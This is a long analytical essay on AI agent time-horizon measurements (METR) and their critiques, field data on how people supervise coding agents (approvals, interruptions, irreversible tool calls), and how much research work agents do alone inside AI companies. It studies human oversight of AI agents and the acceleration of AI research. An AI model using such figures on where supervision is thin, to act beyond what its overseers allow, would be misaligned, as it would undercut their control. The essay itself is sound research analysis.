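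The same problem had already arisen with Opus 4.6. METR publishes some of its tasks and keeps the rest private. On the private tasks alone, its estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to just over 7. Training on the public tasks could have produced that gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The gap came mostly from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

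The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, but the order of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the test, and an unusually easy set raises every model's estimate. METR is therefore more confident about the trend than about any one model's horizon.

The trend has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

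Larger figures now circulate, but they may not come from timed tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from an index of general capability, using the past relationship between such scores and time horizons. It may be right, but it is a forecast of what a test would find.

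METR has since extended its testing to more open-ended tasks and to tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) uses these tasks to give an update on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

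### Are the tasks too clean?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the test is so unlike real work that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out most work where people would disagree about what counts as a good result. The agent never has to deal with other agents, seldom has to economise on a limited resource, and faces few tasks that penalise mistakes.

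METR agrees with much of this, and Witkin took the list of differences from METR's paper. METR warns on its page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and can't be scored automatically. It adds that the tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude.

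The disagreement is over whether the trend holds. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence against the view that agents have improved only at the tidiest puzzles. It is weaker evidence against Witkin's view, because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score. METR's follow-up work also gives reason to doubt the trend, because agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

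The November update tested more work that needs judgement. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links this pattern to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If that is the main cause, METR's original tasks come from the kind of work where models improve fastest, and a horizon measured on them will tend to overstate the ability of an agent that has to choose a research direction or decide what a client wants. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

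Tests on real work support the same reading. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee. In October 2026, agents working alone inside OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

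METR has also tried a measure that isn't pass/fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Unlike a pass mark, the measure gives credit for partial progress. But the contest has a single, easily measured goal, so the result is weak evidence about work with no agreed score.

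### Are the human times right?

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human times used to calculate it, and METR's choice of people affects the horizon in at least two ways.

The first is familiarity with the project. The people METR hires are skilled, but they start each task without it, much as a freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect with a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 16-hour task would take someone who knew the project between one and three hours. METR reasonably advises readers to treat its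 hours as those of a person with little or no background in the project, but headlines rarely mention this.

The second problem is that METR averages times from successful attempts only. If most people fail a task but one expert finishes it quickly, the task may get a short time and look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. This problem makes agents look worse than they should compared with everyone who tried the tasks, while the first makes them look better than they should compared with an experienced insider.

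After the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By its own analysis, four out of five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size also create a bias, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. Correcting for this bias might cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

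METR's main defence is that the trend can be right even if the hours are wrong. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Agents would then reach any given length about 14 months later than the chart suggests, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at 131 days each. ErnestScribbler's results support this defence. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with easy ones and could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

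Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a subtler problem with the trend by dropping the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so the best models passed through most of the easier range in those years. Some of the apparent speed of that period probably came from the scale. Growth since then has been in the range where difficulty rises steadily, so it is more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier.

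### Is 50% too low a bar?

The result for Mythos Preview alarmed people on social media in May 2026. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that generative AI's main weakness is its unreliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address at all. Some commentators worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the test. Marcus argued that this was true only at the 50% success level, and that the test had plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%.

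METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth as long, and for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth as long. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. The 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so it follows a similar trend but lags behind. METR expects the same for success rates above 80% but has not measured it.

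A 99% horizon is hard to measure in practice because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short and nearly all free of faults. If a mistake in the scoring program made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score only 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. Marcus is right that nobody has data at this level. A time horizon of any length is the wrong evidence for judging whether an agent can do a job where one failure in a hundred is unacceptable.

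On the two longer groups of tasks in the original test, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues from such results that it would be fairer to compare agents with the human success rate at each length than with a fixed 50%, since people fail more often as tasks get longer. On that comparison, agents would match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given little weight to the human success rates, on the grounds that the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That caution seems right. Someone who gives up on an eight-hour test for a stranger may well finish the same job for an employer, so the 51% probably understates what people can do.

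The low bar matters more when the operator has to find the failures. In METR's test, a program finds them immediately and at almost no cost. In practice, an operator who gives an agent work at its 50% horizon has to find out which half went wrong. That may take a minute for a program that either runs or crashes, but checking a market analysis properly could take a person nearly as long as writing it, in which case the agent saves much less labour than the horizon implies. A spammer who loses nothing from a failed attempt may not need to check at all, so an agent that succeeds half the time is already good enough for spam.

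## How much people supervise agents in everyday use

METR tests agents without human involvement during the run, but in everyday use people approve actions, answer questions and stop agents that go wrong. Much of the evidence on how often they do this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

Anthropic had two sources of data. The first is Claude Code, its own product, where it can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked and when somebody interrupted. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming. The second is Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. It covers many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic sees only single tool calls with the text around them, and can't reliably link the calls into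 sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them.

The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is most likely to be present. They leave out runs started by a timer or another program.

### How long agents work between messages

In this study, a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months studied. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

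Independent data give a similar picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so agents do sometimes work alone for an hour, but very rarely.

A long turn may contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Jellyfish also reports that in 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for at most 30% of the time. This is partly because of how activity is measured. Typing a message takes a few minutes at most, which is a smaller share of a longer turn, and a person reading the output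 would apparently count as inactive.

### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

During the study period, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command unless the user had changed the settings, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Full auto-approve removes these requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it on in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users, which suggests that people don't stop paying attention as they gain experience.

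Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because refusing a request and interrupting are two ways to stop the same mistake. If Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file, a user who approves each action can refuse the edit without interrupting. A user with auto-approve on has to notice the problem and interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

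That is plausible, but averages can't show that the people who auto-approve also interrupt. The comparison also covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out five months later, a user had to average about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed newcomers toward approvals.

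It is also unclear how closely people watch agents. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored agents in real time. They mostly assigned small tasks and reviewed the output afterwards. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. These findings may not conflict, since developers who glance at the screen occasionally might fit both descriptions.

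The reasons for stopping help to show what the interruptions are for. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
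| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of these interruptions seem aimed at preventing a disaster. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A high interruption rate is therefore better evidence of people steering an agent than of people guarding against harm.

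Two studies disagree on whether Claude or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. They had expected a figure closer to Anthropic's and do not explain the difference. The two studies may count clarifications differently, and developers who publish their logs are not typical users. Anthropic's finding that Claude limits its own autonomy by asking still needs confirmation from outside the company.

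Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections that users made after a turn had finished, such as rejecting the result or reporting that it didn't work. These followed about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as interruptions. A user who has turned off every approval request but sends back half the results is still directing the work closely, but auto-approve and interruption rates don't count these corrections.

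People mostly direct the goal and the approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around 10 actions by the agent, about 5 for novices and 12 for experts. People who know the subject well seem to get more independent work out of each instruction.

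### What a million tool calls can show

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

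The 73% could be too high, and Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When it checked Claude's classifications, those that found no human involved were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes found a human where there was none. For instance, a message that an agent is moderating contains a person's words, although that person isn't steering the agent.

But that bound applies only to involvement that leaves a trace in the tool call or its context, so the figure could also be too low. If an agent drafts replies to customers and an employee reads each one in the company's own software before it goes out, Anthropic can't see that review. Such review can be common with coding agents. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub between May and July 2025. In 78.9%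 of them, one developer both reviewed the agent's code and made any fixes. Someone looking only at the agent's tool calls could miss all of that work.

The 0.8% figure could also be too high or too low. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade is real or simulated, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, so some of the actions counted as irreversible probably had no consequences. Claude may also have missed some irreversible actions, since a command to delete a file looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

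Agents make many harmless tool calls, such as reading files, so even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a much larger share of runs can also include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. The true share of runs is probably lower, because these actions are surely concentrated in certain kinds of agent, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

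Human involvement also varied with task complexity, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may assign more of the complex tasks.

### Why businesses keep agents on short runs

Claude Code users can change how much freedom the agent has from task to task, but companies that build agents for their staff or customers often fix this in the design. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied such systems between April and November 2025. They surveyed 306 practitioners and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems, in fields from healthcare to software maintenance.

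Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% reported fewer than 10 (the paper also gives this as "at most 10") and 47% reported fewer than 5. Sixteen of the 20 case-study systems followed a workflow that developers set out in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each part by itself but can't choose a different plan. Only one of the 20 systems explored freely, in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

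The builders said they had deliberately given up some capability for control. Reliability was their biggest difficulty, and correctness failures increased as tasks became more complex. They also struggled to detect failures. A team can compile and test an agent's code quickly, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only after money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Some teams responded by giving agents read-only access. For example, an agent that investigates outages writes a report and leaves the repair to engineers.

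These companies save a lot of time even with short runs. Interviewees said that agents taking several minutes still finished about ten times faster than people, and 15 of the 20 systems could work in the background. A company that already saves most of the time on a task has little reason to risk a serious error to save the rest.

The 68% represents only about 41 systems, and the survey reached people largely through events and networks connected to the University of California, Berkeley. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025. The builders' step counts are probably more out of date than their reasons, because an insurance mistake still takes as long to discover when the agent is more capable.

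### Larger tasks and fewer approvals in 2026

People gave agents much larger tasks during the first half of 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of OpenAI's Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated these times from the requests, so the figures don't measure whether Codex succeeded.

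In one week in June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI still ran only one agent at a time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% did, while 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. On a single day in June, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, and the top 1% had about 71 hours or more. These totals can exceed 24 hours because they add up the time of agents working in parallel.

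*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by Copilot and found no human intervention in 58%. When people did intervene, the median was two rounds. The sample includes pull requests that nobody merged, so the 58% is not the share of work that people accepted unchanged.

Claude Code users were meanwhile removing approval requests. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users approved 97% of the individual requests they received but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Now that Auto mode is the default, a session without approval requests is no longer good evidence that the user trusts Claude, because the user may never have opened the settings.

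Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code users kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Yet users objected to the agent's work about as often in those sessions as in others. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), review is the supervisory task developers most often hand to other agents, and some developers review the work themselves after several rounds of agent review.

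### Could agents be given more latitude?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It partly bases this claim on a comparison between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs. An agent that works seven times faster than a person could finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, so there may be no gap for the longest turns.

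The median turn length is even weaker evidence of what an agent can do, because somebody who asks for a one-line change gets a short turn even if the agent could have handled a much bigger job.

Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. If people gave the same model longer tasks as they came to trust it, they had presumably been underusing it before. But people adopt new models gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so a jump could be hard to see. Jellyfish Research saw a jump in spring 2026, when the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90.

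Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, even as human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But new models arrived during those months, so employees may have intervened less because Claude Code was becoming more capable, rather than because they were starting to use capability it already had.

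The best support for the overhang comes from OpenAI, whose staff delegate far more than its outside customers do with the same product. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, the two groups would use the product similarly. They attribute the difference to factors such as access to files, skills, management expectations and arrangements for reviewing the work. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, so other companies might not get the same results by allowing the same freedom.

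The rival explanation is that people hold back because failures are costly. A simple calculation shows how this could make sense even with a very capable agent. Suppose a success saves B hours, a failure costs C hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Letting it work unchecked pays off only if:

pB > (1 − p)C, or C/B < p/(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, delegating to an agent is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure is smaller than the benefit from a success. At 80%, the harm can be up to four times the benefit, and at 99% up to 99 times. The same agent could therefore deserve full latitude on a prototype and very little on a payroll system, where restricting it would be sensible and would not waste its capability.

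Developers' answers support this explanation. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy. Of 175 responses, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. ITmedia's Japanese news report *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる* describes a survey of 2,063 developers by the firm SlashData. Only 7% said that nothing restricted the autonomy they gave agents, and 34% blamed the difficulty of predicting what a task would cost to run. Cost is a third explanation, since an agent can be too expensive to leave running even if it never fails.

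However, people don't seem to very carefully match the freedom they give agents to the risk. In the data from Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities such as testing and security work explained only 2.1%. Risk doesn't seem to be the main reason developers differ, even though someone who writes banking software faces higher stakes in every activity than a hobbyist does. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a fault could injure someone, reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

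Both explanations are probably right for different work. Agents probably have unused capability in programming tasks where automated tests catch mistakes easily, and much less in fields such as medicine and law, where an expert may need hours to check the result. Usage data alone can't measure this unused capability, because they record how much autonomy people gave agents, not what would have happened with more. Measuring it would take an experiment that assigns comparable users different levels of agent autonomy and counts the failures found later. Anthropic reports that business customers using Auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but those customers chose to turn it on, and the figure doesn't account for any faults in the extra code.

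## How much research agents do alone inside AI companies

The research departments of AI companies are probably the best place to see what agents do when people place few limits on them. Researchers there use the strongest models, often before anyone else can, know where those models tend to go wrong, and hardly have to ration their use. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, more than double September's, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If agents still need help under these conditions, an operator with an ordinary budget who reports that an agent needed none would have to explain why.

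That comparison only works for tasks of similar difficulty. Building new AI systems is harder than a lot of office work, so an agent that can't do it unaided might still handle a company's invoices well.

### Three agent-workdays for every human one

OpenAI published its first detailed figures in September 2026. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, added up across parallel agents and any sub-agents they start. The figure doesn't mean that agents did the work of three researchers.

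Like the longest turns in Claude Code, these hours may contain little work. Hours spent on failed attempts count the same as hours spent on successful ones, and five sub-agents that all read the same files add five times as many hours as one. But an hour of successful coding might replace most of a person's workday.

In November OpenAI reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, these are calendar days, including weekends. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so the increase since August is larger than it looks. The November figure is equivalent to about two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

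Progress has not kept pace with the elevenfold growth in agent run time. OpenAI tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's version. The two versions use different benchmarks, and most of the extra agent time is recent enough that its benefits may not have reached a finished model. Even so, growth in run time is not the same as growth in research.

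Success on actual tasks is better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. For example, if agents succeeded at 30 out of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 15 without help.

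A count of interventions doesn't show which were routine approvals and which were crucial hints, but OpenAI says agents need significant steering, especially on more complex tasks.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fraction may understate the agents' role in planning, because a plan takes few words. "Drop the second experiment and scale up the first" may settle a month of work, while the code that follows runs to thousands of lines. More usefully, OpenAI says directly that people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

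### Why the success rate doubled

The November report has a measure closer to independence, the estimated share of tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied greatly by type of work. The next table combines OpenAI's headline rates with two more from iXBT's Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

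| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents complete nearly half of research tasks, but their success varies widely by type of task. They do well at watching and explaining, and much worse at building things that other work depends on. TechRadar's figures for broader categories fit this pattern: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

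OpenAI's September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcomes its classifier marked as uncertain, which could make the reported success rate too high or too low. Suppose a classifier marks 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain and 46% of the other 70, or about 32, as successful. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. A session can also look successful when it ends and turn out later to contain a mistake, which TechRadar mentions as one reason OpenAI's agents need close supervision.

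OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, a hypothetical agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks would succeed 30% of the time overall if a tenth of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference coding. If monitoring grew to four tenths, its overall success rate would rise to 47% even though the agent had not improved. Such a shift may have happened at OpenAI, because the September report found that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents do best, were among the uses that had grown most since January.

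Changes in delegation can also hide improvement. Researchers who trust agents more will give them harder problems, and OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human corrects for only some of this, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March. The agents also improved a lot on fixed tests, so for now it seems safe to conclude that they got better, but not that they became exactly twice as good.

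### Who had the main ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea, with models helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, credited people with all the ideas they named.

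Credit is hard to divide in cases like the second pre-training example, because the idea came from the researcher but might have gone nowhere without the change. Another weakness of interviews is that people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. If an agent suggested five directions and a researcher took one up a week later, the researcher could easily forget where it came from. So "all the ideas came from people" may slightly overstate people's role, though they would have to have forgotten a lot for most of the ideas to have come from agents.

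Researchers still think they are better than agents at deciding which ideas deserve attention. They complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people have to check before scaling it up. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

Even so, researchers would be reluctant to go back to working without agents. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and they reflect only how useful the agents are. An agent can be extremely useful even if a person has to tell it what to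 do every half hour.

### Minutes at work, hours in tests

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used success rates from real work to calculate time horizons like METR's, and found a very large gap between his results and METR's. At 80% success, he puts the horizon of OpenAI's agents on internal work at 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October, and from this Naam gets about 9 minutes.

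Estimates based on tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough check. If METR's curve passes through 46% and 35% at the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam is partly luck, because he used more of the data and adjusted it. Rounding in the two percentages could by itself put the 80% horizon anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes, but it can't account for a horizon of nine hours.

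The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam bases his claim of slow growth on the 80% horizon between June and October. His claim looks right for jobs that researchers could delegate without checking, but too pessimistic for jobs where they can tolerate frequent failures.

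**Ambiguous and impossible tasks.** Some tasks are so vague or so badly set up that nobody could complete them, and sometimes the agent's tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this. It matters most at high success rates, because impossible tasks limit the score of even a perfect agent. Removing different shares of impossible tasks from the October figures and refitting the curve gives:

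| Share of tasks assumed impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Even the last row is far from nine hours, so Naam seems right that his conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the adjustment. One could also object to his making the adjustment at all, since an operator whose agent fails because of a broken tool still has no result. And as Lee points out, people in real workplaces are often unsure what needs doing, and goals change along the way. Working that out is part of the job. The adjusted figures are better for judging the model, and the raw ones for judging what an operator will get.

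The best reply to Naam is that METR's hours are based on skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in its small comparison. Naam allows for a gap of up to ten times. The longest 80% horizon he gives from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. An insider might do the same work in 13 to 48 minutes, a range that includes OpenAI's 16 minutes.

His nine hours is an extrapolation from capability scores. An insider would need between half an hour and an hour and three quarters for the same work, which reduces the gap from 33 times to about two to seven times. However, this assumes that OpenAI's classifier estimated how long one of the company's own researchers would take. If it estimated the time for a competent outsider, most of the gap would remain.

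METR chooses its tasks in advance, but researchers choose what to give an agent and lose little if it fails. Someone with a large budget may well try an agent on a problem it will probably fail. This lowers the success rate even though the agent is no worse. It could also explain why the success rate grows slowly, if people keep moving on to harder problems as agents improve. But researchers also learn what agents are bad at and stop giving them those tasks, which raises the success rate. Without a fixed set of tasks, it isn't possible to tell which effect is larger.

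Together these replies could account for most of the difference. METR's hours and OpenAI's minutes are much closer when both are measured by how long the same person would take, and real work is messier than any test. Naam is still right that an 80% horizon of several hours doesn't mean a model can reliably do several hours of an experienced employee's work alone.

### What METR found at Anthropic

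Anthropic has published less data of this kind, but in 2026 it let METR examine its internal records. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied results from unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

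In conclusions quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

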